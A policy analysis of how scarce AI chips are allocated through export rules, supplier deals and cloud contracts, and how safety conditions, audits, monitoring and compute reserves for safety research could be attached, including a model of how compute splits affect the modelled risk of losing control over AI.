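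The European Union included a similar power in its Chips Act of 2023, a response to the 2021 shortage. The Council, which represents the member states, must first declare a crisis. The European Commission may then send priority orders to chip plants that accepted this obligation in return for official status or public money. The plants must fill these orders before other contracts, at a fair price, but the orders can only serve critical sectors such as health, energy, transport and defence. They could help a ventilator maker but probably not an AI company, and European plants make none of the leading accelerators.

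The GAIN AI Act would have made chip designers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other embargoed countries. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill. Nvidia objected that the company never deprived American customers to serve others, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon and Microsoft, which would have gained priority, supported the proposal. Congress left it out of the final bill that December. A month later BIS put a similar requirement into the H200 terms, but the exporter only has to certify that American buyers are not being delayed. A buyer that disagrees has no claim of its own, whereas the Act would have given it a right to chips.

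China, which is short of both domestic and American accelerators, appears to use more direct methods. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had begun to intervene in how SMIC, the country's largest foundry, distributed its output, giving priority to Huawei, which designs the leading Chinese AI chips. The report relied on unnamed sources, and no published rule sets out the order of priority after Huawei. If the report is right, Huawei gets priority at SMIC through government intervention, much as Nvidia gets it at TSMC through purchase commitments.

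### What the conditions are about

The table sorts the conditions in these rules, deals and proposals by what they require of a buyer. "Investment" includes payments to the US government. A condition counts as AI safety if it depends on how a developer tests or limits its models, or prevents accidents with them.

| Measure | Condition | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | Located in one of 18 allied countries | Nationality |
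| Diffusion Rule | Within the country's cap | Nationality |
| Diffusion Rule | Secure data centre, for authorised companies | Security |
| Diffusion Rule | Government agreement, to double the cap | Security |
| Gulf deals | Matching investment in the US | Investment |
| Gulf deals | Security and reporting requirements | Security |
| March 2026 draft | Monitoring, anti-cluster software, site visits | Security |
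| March 2026 draft | Investment or guarantees at 200,000 chips | Investment |
| H200 terms | No delay to American buyers; half of US volume | Nationality |
| H200 terms | Customer checks, laboratory tests, no weapons use | Security |
| H200 terms | 25% tariff | Investment |
| November 2026 rule | Licence in five countries unless American | Nationality |
| November 2026 rule | Licence to supply large rentals to Chinese companies | Nationality |
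| Defense Production Act | Needed for national defence | Security |
| EU Chips Act | Critical sector in a declared crisis | Security |
| GAIN AI Act (not passed) | American buyers first | Nationality |

Seven of the conditions are about security, six about nationality, three about investment and none about AI safety. Some of these labels are debatable, because officials justify the nationality conditions on security grounds and the March draft would have accepted security guarantees in place of investment. Reclassifying those conditions would still leave none about AI safety.

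A few conditions come close to safety requirements. The ban on using H200s for biological weapons addresses a danger that also worries AI safety researchers, but it is a long-standing rule for exports of all kinds and does not address whether a model could help someone make such a weapon. According to the White House, the Diffusion Rule's agreements between governments were meant to encourage shared values in developing and using AI, but they required governments to align their export controls, clean energy and technology security. The rules on model weights required a company to stop adversaries from stealing its model, but the company could have met them in full without ever testing the model for dangerous behaviour.

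President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require companies training the largest models to report their safety tests, but it did not make their access to chips depend on what they reported. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

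## How safety conditions could be attached to allocation

None of the export rules or supplier policies described so far makes a developer's supply of chips depend on how carefully it develops AI. Anyone designing such a rule would have to decide who writes the safety test, what it measures, what proof to accept and what a customer gains by passing. They would also need to monitor customers after delivery and hear appeals from those they refused. Researchers have worked out partial answers since 2023, and a few suppliers have cut off customers over their conduct, though for reasons other than AI safety.

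### Who writes the test

The chip supplier could write the safety test most quickly, since Nvidia already vets buyers to comply with export controls and could add questions about safety. But Nvidia knows more about chips than about the dangers of AI models, and it owns shares in some of the developers it would judge. A cloud provider that wrote the test would often be judging a competitor.

A government could require every supplier to apply the test, which would put much more pressure on customers. If only Nvidia applied it, a developer that failed could buy from AMD or rent Google's TPUs, and would lose only its scarcity rent. If every supplier applied it, the developer would have to go without chips, and would lose everything they are worth to it above their price. Suppliers could try to agree on a common test without a government, but competition law might stop them.

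The work could also be split, with a regulator or standards body writing the test, independent auditors applying it, and the supplier only checking that the customer has a valid certificate. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between developers and regulators in roughly this way. It compares cloud providers to banks, which verify customers and report suspicious payments, and to airlines, which check passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding. The paper argues that regulators often rely on what AI companies report about themselves, which may not be reliable, while a cloud provider has its own records and serves several developers at once.

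### What the test could measure

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. The proposed requirements mostly concern a developer's models, security and governance. A safety condition on chip allocation could include requirements of all three kinds.

A published safety policy is the easiest item to check, since a sales clerk can quickly find it online. But it is weak evidence, because the company wrote the policy and can change it. A supplier could also ask, for example, for a director to sign a statement that the company follows the policy.

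Security is easier to audit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs, but only one at the fifth could hope to stop a hostile state. Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third level at the time. Better security protects a model from theft, but a very secure company can still train a dangerous model.

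An outside evaluation examines the model itself, for example by testing whether it can help with cyberattacks or making weapons. Scholefield and colleagues point out that changing the wording of a test can significantly change the result, and that nobody can anticipate every way a model might do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

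Evaluations also raise false alarms. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that answers biology questions correctly may still be no help to a novice trying to make a weapon. If a supplier refused chips to every developer with a high-scoring model, it would therefore turn away some whose models are harmless. It would do better to ask those developers what safeguards they have.

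If a supplier cut a developer's chip allocation for reporting accidents, the developer would report fewer of them. A condition on incident reporting should reward prompt and complete reports, however bad the incidents were.

All of these measures share a timing problem. A developer orders chips months or years before using them to train a model, so an evaluator can test only the developer's previous model. Belfield proposes checking again at later stages. Before a very large training run, the developer would submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as the builders of nuclear power plants do. Regulators could then review independent test results before allowing the model's release. To copy this approach, a supplier would deliver chips in batches and check the developer between deliveries.

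| Measure | Proof a supplier could accept | What the proof misses |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | The document and a signed statement | Whether staff follow the policy |
| Outside evaluation | A report from a government institute or independent laboratory | Dangers nobody tested for, and the next model |
| Security | An auditor's certificate against a known standard | What the developer does with its own model |
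| Incident reporting | Past reports, with spot checks of records | Incidents the developer hid or never noticed |

The supplier also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Some researchers whose work Scholefield and colleagues review want developers to provide evidence of safety, so that regulators don't have to prove danger. This approach suits allocation because the supplier can withhold scarce chips until the customer provides the evidence. But the evidence available today supports only a modest claim, such as "this developer has reasonable security and lets outsiders test its models", so it would not justify advertising approved customers as safe.

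### What passing could earn

A customer that meets a safety condition could get a larger share, permission to buy at all, an earlier place in the queue or a lower price. In the three-customer example, a supplier has 100 units, A needs 80, B needs 50 and C needs 20, and a uniform cap gives them 40, 40 and 20. To offer a larger share for passing a safety audit, the supplier could reserve 30 units for customers that pass and divide the other 70 among all three under the same rule.

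Suppose only B passes. It takes the 30 reserved units and still needs 20. The per-customer cap on the remaining 70 units settles at 30, so A gets 30, C gets 20, and B gets the 20 it still needs, for a total of 50.

If a unit is 1,000 chips and each chip costs $10,000 less than the same compute elsewhere, the 10 extra units B gets for passing are worth $100 million. A loses 10 units, worth the same amount. The supplier still sells 100 units, so the reward costs it nothing.

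| Who passes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or no reserve | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Only B | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Only A | 55 | 25 | 20 |
| Both A and B | 40 | 40 | 20 |

A will probably respond, because once B has passed, A can get back from 30 units to 40 by passing too, which is worth $100 million. If A passes first, B drops to 25 units and can recover 15 by passing, worth $150 million. Each gains at least $100 million by passing, whatever the other does, so both will pass if it costs each of them less than that. A and B then get 40 units each and every customer's share is the same as it would be without the reserve, but the supplier's two largest customers have paid for audits and better safety practices.

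C gains nothing by passing an audit, because it already gets its full 20 units. That is reasonable if C is too small to train a dangerous model, and it spares C the cost. But if C is small and reckless, the reserve gives it no reason to change.

A supplier could reach C by making the test a requirement for buying anything. C would then have 20 units at stake, worth $200 million, and A and B would each have $400 million at stake. This threat is much stronger, but carrying it out could be expensive. If the supplier refused A, it could sell B and C only the 70 units they need and would be left with 30,000 chips. At a list price of $30,000, that is $900 million of lost sales unless other customers are waiting to buy those chips.

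An earlier place in the queue is worth more when the queue is long. Suppose the supplier ships 10,000 chips a quarter and customers A, B and C are each waiting for 10,000. If the supplier moves C from third place to first, C gets its chips six months sooner. If each chip earns its owner $2 an hour after costs, the earlier delivery is worth about $88 million to C. A and B each wait three months longer.

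The larger share, the right to buy and the earlier place in the queue all lose their value when the shortage ends, so B then gains nothing by passing the audit. A discount would keep its value in a glut, because the supplier pays for it. A 1% discount on B's 40,000 chips would be worth $12 million, which might pay for an audit but would not persuade a company to delay a profitable model.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to reward the whole industry for improving safety. A government, or several together, would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices and release them gradually. For example, it might review orders every six months, filling half of each and holding back the rest until at least the next review. It would publish the safety measures that developers and governments had to improve before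 it released more.

Sastry and colleagues list serious drawbacks. Officials would gain great power over a whole technology, chips would become more expensive, and stored chips would lose value as newer ones arrived. At the latest quarter's rate of sales, holding back half of Nvidia's data-centre chips for six months would mean buying about $108 billion of them. A shared reward is also a weak incentive for each developer, because one that spent heavily on safety would pay the full cost while its rivals received the same extra chips. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of the measures they describe are desirable.

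### At the chip sale

Safety conditions could be attached to a chip sale, a cloud contract, an export licence or a lock on the chip. Sastry and colleagues argue that hardware suits this purpose better than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy and share. A supplier can count chips and refuse to hand them over, and only a few companies make the best ones.

Chip designers are the smallest group, so a condition on chip sales would need the fewest people to apply it. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested in 2023 that the United States sell its best chips only to buyers who agree to minimum standards. Belfield proposes that governments let a company accumulate huge numbers of the newest chips only if it submits to oversight. The reasoning is that these chips are scarce and developers can't do without them, so access is a strong incentive to take part.

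Conditions attached to chip sales could also apply to companies that own their data centres. SpaceX trains its Grok models on its own chips, so nobody could impose a condition on it through a cloud contract.

But the buyer is often a cloud provider rather than the developer. Nvidia would have to make the provider pass the condition on to its tenants, and then trust the provider to enforce it. TSMC, one step further back in the supply chain, already checks whether data centres are ready for its chips, but checking whether a building has electricity is much easier than checking whether a developer tests its models properly.

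The supplier also can't take chips back after delivery if a customer breaks its promises, so its only remaining penalty is to withhold the next order. That threat has some force while developers want each new generation of chips.

Belfield discusses a way to monitor chips in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to chips chosen at random. A chip that answers late may be busy with a training run that the company hasn't declared. The auditor learns whether the chip was busy, but not what it was working on.

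### In the cloud contract

A cloud provider keeps the chips, so it can stop serving a customer at any time. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gives this as a main reason for regulating rented compute. The paper calls on the US government to require providers to run know-your-customer checks, partly because Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy, and partly because officials had little idea who was developing the most powerful models.

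In their scheme, the provider would:

- identify the customer, its directors and its ultimate owners;
- record in general terms what the compute is for, and who else will use it if the customer sublets;
- watch for changes, such as a customer that said it would answer users' questions but starts training a model;
- report customers that match a high-risk profile to the government.

Egan and Heim designed the checks mainly for national security, but saw that they could also serve safety. If the government made leading AI companies' voluntary safety commitments compulsory, a provider could confirm that a customer had met them before granting it access.

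The checks would apply only above a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested setting it at the compute used for the largest models of the time, and expected it to affect a handful of customers. Providers can easily measure how much compute a customer uses because they bill by the chip-hour. An H100 running at a third of its peak speed performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, takes about 84 million H100-hours. At October's rental prices that costs around $230 million. No provider would overlook a bill that large, but a customer who split the work among several providers might go unnoticed unless the providers compared records.

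According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can also verify a customer's identity, count the operations the customer runs and probably tell large-scale training from answering users. But it can't tell what data the customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety test without looking at confidential code or data. Better technology could let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but Heim and colleagues say it needs more research. A provider also can't cut off one dangerous model while leaving the rest of the account running.

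A provider that applied a safety condition would have to rely on someone else's certificate for the developer's practices, and use its own records to check what the developer declared. Suppose a developer says that its cluster serves users of a model that has already passed an evaluation. If the pattern of use shows that the cluster is training a new model, the provider can ask for an explanation. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work. A provider could respond to a breach by stopping one job, reducing the customer's compute or closing its account.

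In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. That year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train the most powerful models, ask what they would use it for, and be able to cut off their access. The governor vetoed the bill.

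Legal duties may achieve little without penalties. Egan and Heim describe how American banks mostly ignored a 1970s law on reporting large cash payments until 1985, when the authorities fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply. A cloud provider is similarly tempted to overlook problems, because it would have to question its largest customers.

### In the export licence

Licences have legal force, and exporters already know how to apply for them. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Burga, 2025) gives the most detailed design for using licences as a reward. Burga, who works at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposed cutting the Diffusion Rule's licence-free limit from about 1,700 H100s a year per company to 200 in countries with a higher risk of smuggling. Chips that BIS had certified as secure would keep the full limit.

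To get the certificate, a chip designer would have to show that its chips resist tampering and either reveal whether someone has moved them to a forbidden country or become much less useful there. BIS would set these goals and let designers choose how to meet them, because officials can't write precise specifications for technology that doesn't exist yet. Designers would pay for the tests and report any evidence that someone had defeated the protections, and BIS could withdraw the certificate.

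Burga argues that broad bans hurt American sales without making smuggled chips any less useful, while a graded limit gives companies a reason to build safer products. The precedent is a 2016 rule that exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it well enough. American cloud providers now advertise that they meet the standard.

The proposal would need new figures, because BIS has since removed most of the Diffusion Rule. It also tests the chip, so BIS would learn nothing about the buyer's AI. The same design could allow any developer 200 chips a year, and 1,700 with a safety certificate. But 1,700 chips are too few to matter to the leading developers, so a safety version would need much higher limits.

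The leading American developers don't need an export licence to buy chips for data centres in the United States. A safety condition on licences would therefore apply to a cloud company in Malaysia but not to most of the companies that train the most powerful models.

O'Keefe (2024) argues in *Chips for Peace* that safety rules in one country alone would drive developers and money to countries with weaker rules. The paper therefore proposes placing the safety condition on countries. The United States and its allies would first regulate their own developers, then share the benefits of AI with other countries, and jointly use export controls against countries that stayed outside the agreement. Belfield proposes a similar agreement, in which an international agency would certify each country's regulation and only certified countries could import the newest chips.

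Experts from an international body would inspect member countries, members would review each other, and a country that broke the rules could lose access to chips and advanced models. O'Keefe, who modelled the plan on nuclear energy treaties, admits that the comparison is imperfect because AI chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium. Governments might also be lenient with their own leading companies. Placing conditions on countries is also crude, because it would cut off a careful developer in a country that refused to join but let a careless one in a member country keep its chips for as long as its own regulator tolerated it.

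### On the chip

Designers could also build conditions into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) discusses chips that could report their approximate location, limit how many other chips they connect to, or work only while they hold a valid licence, which an authority would renew as long as the owner complied.

Location is the simplest condition to check. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Burga says that the most advanced chips can already do this. An owner can disconnect a chip from the network, but the missing replies would then be a reason to investigate.

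A renewable licence would fix the biggest weakness of a chip sale by letting the supplier stop a customer from using a chip after delivery. But the lock that enforces the licence would be a tempting target for thieves and hostile governments. O'Gara and colleagues say that more work is needed on protection against physical tampering, the owner's privacy and the time it takes to change chip designs. Chips already in data centres may lack the necessary parts.

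A lock built into a chip can enforce an allocation decision, but people still have to make that decision. The chip can measure how much computation it performs, and perhaps its location, but not whether a developer tests its models honestly.

| Place | Developers it reaches | Can the supplier withdraw supply later? | What the supplier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | Owners of data centres; tenants only indirectly | Only future orders | Little after delivery |
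| Cloud contract | Tenants | Yes, at once | Identity, amount of use, probably training or not |
| Export licence | Buyers abroad | Mostly future licences | What exporters and buyers report |
| Lock on the chip | Anyone who uses the chip | Yes, if the lock holds | Location or amount of use |

Cloud contracts are the best place to start attaching safety conditions, because providers already have the records, can stop service, and can correct a mistaken refusal by switching the machines back on. A companion rule is needed for developers that own their chips. Heim and colleagues, and Egan and Heim, both consider extending their schemes to companies that supply themselves with large amounts of compute.

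### Suppliers that have acted on conduct

Cloud providers already make access conditional on conduct through acceptable-use policies, which customers accept when they open an account. These policies typically forbid crime, attacks on other people's computers and spam, but they do not normally require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

Providers can enforce the policies quickly. In January 2021 AWS suspended Parler, a social network, because it wasn't removing posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline about a day after AWS gave it notice. Parler sued, but the judge refused to order AWS to restore the service while the case continued. Parler took about five weeks to return with another host.

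In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. It began a review and in late September disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It relied on its own business records and said it had not looked at the customer's data. Heim and colleagues had argued that a provider could enforce rules this way.

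The case also shows how a safety condition could fail. Microsoft acted after journalists published their findings, so its own monitoring was not enough. The *Guardian* reported that the unit moved the data soon after the first article and planned to store it with AWS. A customer that can switch providers loses little when one refuses it. Moving a large training run during a shortage would be much harder, because the customer would first have to find thousands of free chips on one network.

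The closest thing to a safety condition in an AI compute deal is a claim by Elon Musk about SpaceX's May 2026 agreement to lease its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Musk said SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, as reported by Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*. He also wrote that SpaceX would supply AI companies that were "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity", according to the programmer Willison. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier, but said he was comfortable with the lease after spending time with senior staff, who impressed him.

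This is a very weak safety condition. Musk set the test himself and judged it on evidence from conversations. Nobody has published a definition of harm or a way for Anthropic to dispute his decision. Analysts told Roytburg that the deal was commercially motivated, since SpaceX had more compute than Grok could use and was preparing to go public.

The right to reclaim the compute did not appear in the announcement, and nobody outside Anthropic and SpaceX knows whether it is in the contract. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and reports no term about harm. The public can't read the agreements because SpaceX told regulators that it did not have to file them. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the first fixed periods end, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

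After those dates SpaceX can give notice for any reason, so it won't need a harm clause to leave. Musk has already said SpaceX might need the compute back "if compute gets super tight", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. If SpaceX gives notice during a shortage and cites safety, Anthropic will have no way to tell whether Musk really wants the chips for Grok. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, thought the provision's wording mattered less than who would apply it.

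### Refusals and appeals

A published test, written reasons and an appeal would give a refused customer some protection. Export licensing already offers some of this, since a company that BIS refuses can appeal to a senior Commerce Department official within 45 days. Private suppliers usually promise much less, and a court may not act before the damage is done, as Parler found.

A customer refused chips under a safety condition would need a way to appeal to someone other than whoever made the decision. If the decision rests on an auditor's certificate, the customer could ask for a second auditor. If the supplier decides, an outside panel could review the decision under a short deadline. If the decision rests on a government test, officials would have to hear the appeal, preferably in a different office from the one that refused the customer.

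The supplier also has to decide what to do with a developer's chips while the developer appeals a failed audit. Suppose the developer was at the front of the queue and the appeal takes six weeks. If the supplier holds 10,000 chips in storage, nobody can use them. If it sends the developer to the back of a queue three quarters long, the developer loses six months even if it wins. A better rule would give the chips to the next customer and promise the developer first claim on the following quarter's production if its appeal succeeds. A wrongful refusal would then delay the developer by at most three months.

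A cloud provider faces a harder choice, because stopping a service can harm the developer's users within minutes. Heim and colleagues' milder penalties would help, since the provider could stop a training run that breaks the condition and keep serving users during the appeal. If the model serving users is itself the danger, the provider would have to act before hearing the appeal, and a fair contract would specify when it may do so.

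## Reserving compute for safety research

An AI company, a government or a chip supplier could set compute aside for safety research, meaning work on making AI systems less likely to cause harm. Whoever ran the reserve would have to judge only whether projects qualified, whereas a supplier that made access to chips conditional on safety would have to judge each customer's conduct and defend its refusals. But in a shortage, reserving compute leaves less for other users, and research that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too.

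### Promises inside AI companies

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised this work a fifth of the compute it had obtained by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

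In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that six people familiar with the team's work all said it never got anything close to 20%. The team received compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassess every quarter. Senior staff routinely rejected its requests for "flex" compute, the extra capacity that researchers can ask for between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. A later *New Yorker* investigation found that the team got 1% to 2% of compute, according to a brief summary by daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

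The promise was vaguely worded. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until a large final instalment. The promise also referred to a fixed stock of compute, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its compute doubled each year, 20 units a year would fall from 20% of the total in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth, and five units a year would fall from 5% to 0.6%. OpenAI later told US senators that it had promised the compute to AI safety, not to the Superalignment team, which would let it count other teams' work as well.

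Most of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute worsened after November 2023. Sutskever voted that month to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence once Altman returned. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources thought only Sutskever had the standing to win the argument over compute. Nobody outside the company could check the promise, so the team had to argue for its compute internally, like any other project.

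Anthropic has published a measurement of safety's share of its compute instead of a target. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how the company divides its compute and how much of its research AI systems now do. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, and research done by AI systems about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

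The 6% is a share of research compute only. It comes from best-effort labels for a single week, and a large training run starting or stopping that week could have changed it a lot. Anthropic's filing for its share offering implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. If research took about 73% of all compute, safety got a little over 4% of the total. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, which would make them much more useful than figures for a single week.

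Companies also use compute to run safety measures. In 2026 OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the extra compute. If the covered work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would use another 2%. That compute is used to guard today's models, not to research how to make later ones safe. A company that counted both monitoring and research as safety compute could report a much larger safety share without doing any more research.

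### Pools for outside researchers

Researchers outside the big companies can rarely afford the prices charged during a boom or sign multi-year contracts. Public pools allocate compute to them based on what they want to study.

The US National Science Foundation, working with other agencies and several companies, began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Nvidia pledged $30 million of computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million of cloud credits. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was an early priority, but the pilot also supports research in fields such as health care and the environment. It accepts proposals from researchers at American institutions and excludes safety researchers abroad and most companies.

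The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has the narrower purpose of funding research on keeping advanced AI systems acting as people intend. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million of cloud computing from AWS. By early 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, with OpenAI among the contributors, and had chosen 60 projects from roughly 800 applications. Many of the rejected applicants needed money for salaries at least as much as they needed chips.

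These pools are small by the industry's standards. Five million pounds is about $6.5 million, which would rent 2.4 million H100-hours at October's transacted price. That is enough to run about 270 H100s for a year and to experiment on small and medium-sized models, but it is less than 3% of the compute needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Some safety research also requires direct access to the newest models, which outsiders can study only on the developer's terms.

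A chip supplier could run a much larger pool. One per cent of Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre sales is about $1.1 billion. If Nvidia reserved chips worth that much and sold them to safety researchers at the list price, it would lose no revenue, but few researchers could afford them. If it gave them away while other buyers were waiting, it would give up $1.1 billion in sales.

### Minimum shares

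Governments could also make companies reserve compute. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The most specific recent proposal is *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It suggests that the US government require each leading AI company to use, for example, at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

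A company with 100,000 accelerators might now use 50,000 for capability research, 5,000 for safety and 45,000 for customers. Under these minimums it would use 5,000 for capability research, 25,000 for safety and 70,000 for customers. The main aim is to slow the development of more powerful models, and the safety minimum puts some of the freed compute to good use. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to non-profit safety organisations.

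The AI Futures Project would begin by requiring companies to reserve about 5% of their compute for safety research, a small enough share that little harm would follow if they secretly spent all of it on capability. Auditors would have the same access as a privileged employee. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy data that outsiders generated with AI, because otherwise they could continue capability research through their customers.

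The group admits that fixed shares are seriously flawed because they provide most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, when it is worth less. The group would eventually prefer a limit on risk, as estimated by outside assessors. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes acting only if automated AI research crosses a set risk threshold. The government would then give companies incentives to move resources to customers or to safety. This is less of a burden in the meantime, but somebody has to notice in time when a company crosses the threshold.

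Rules for the leading developers would also miss a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A 25% minimum for those five would probably have reserved less than an eighth of the total.

No such minimum is in force. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitor their models and accept independent audits, but it does not specify an amount of compute for safety research.

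### Who should give up the compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides all its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra compute for safety research has to come from the other two, and setting a minimum share for safety does not determine how much each loses.

The baseline is 50% of compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Gan follows the company from the point where AI can fully automate coding to the point where it beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, while the company's compute doubles every six months. The risk of permanently losing human control over AI grows with each month that a powerful model is in use and with each increase in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Safety research adds knowledge that reduces all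 later risk by the same proportion.

Returns to safety compute diminish. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share s:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

Nearly tripling the share, from 5% to 14.8%, therefore speeds up learning by only 36%.

#### If customers pay

Gan's regulator lets customers lose up to 11.5% of the value they would have received from the company's services during the 18 months. That value also grows with the square root of compute, so cutting the customers' share of compute from 45% to 35.2% uses the whole allowance (√(35.2/45) is about 0.885). Safety gets 14.8%, capability research keeps its 50%, and every new model arrives on schedule. The modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%.

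The company does better if it does more of its safety research early. It starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and reduces the share in steps, returning to 5% halfway through the gain in capability. The probability then falls to 51% with the same total loss to customers. What the company learns early protects against more of the danger, and customers lose less early on because compute is scarcer and the models are weaker.

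#### If capability research pays

Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces danger by 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when capability research ends.

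The loss from that second delay depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use. The table compares the two sources, starting from a split that gives safety 14.8%. The middle columns show how much each source reduces danger for the same loss of service.

| Share of compute customers can use at the end | Taken from customers | Taken from capability research | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|
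| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 63.5% | 0.084 | 0.084 | Equal |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

If customers could use more than 63.5% of the company's compute once the period ends, an early finish benefits them, so they should give up compute now. If they could use less, delay hurts them little, and capability research should contribute compute.

#### How far to trust the numbers

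These probabilities rest on illustrative assumptions and are not estimates of the real risk. The starting figure of 75% is an example from the AI Futures Project. Gan also had to assume how well safety research works, and chose a value at which a 12-month pause would cut the probability from 75% to 40%, a figure from the same example.

The model adds up danger as a running total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Lowering that probability from 75% to 51% cuts H from 1.39 to 0.71. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the probability falls to 14%, which again roughly halves H. A well-timed safety reserve therefore roughly halves the danger, given the assumed productivity of safety research. If safety research were only a quarter as productive, the best fixed share that customers could fund would lower the probability from 98% to 97%.

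If capability research uses more than 63.5% of a company's compute, the compute for extra safety work should come from that research, however much customers could use. This threshold doesn't depend on the starting probability, but it does depend on other guesses. Gan concludes from Anthropic's filing that Anthropic should take compute for extra safety work from capability research, because its customers are already short of compute. However, the 73% in the filing includes free users and internal use, so Anthropic's true research share could be below the threshold. OpenAI's was about half in 2025.

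The answer also changes with how strongly research depends on compute. Gan assumes that halving research compute slows progress to 71% of its former pace. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar model, where progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which gives 73% if labour stays the same. But once AI agents do the labour, they also run on research compute, so halving it would halve both inputs and the pace of progress. In that extreme case, Gan's threshold drops to 41%, and the compute should come from customers even if they couldn't use any of the freed compute. The case for taking compute from capability research may therefore weaken as AI takes over the research.

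### Telling safety research from capability research

Reserving compute for safety research requires someone to decide which work qualifies. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers came partly from safety research, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. A company required to devote 25% of its compute to safety would have a strong reason to describe such work as safety research.

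Gan tests what happens if safety compute also advances capability, at a fifth of the rate of capability research. A regulator that sets the shares of compute without knowing whether safety compute has this effect can face a probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than one that knows. Not knowing how productive safety research is raises that probability by at most 0.28 points.

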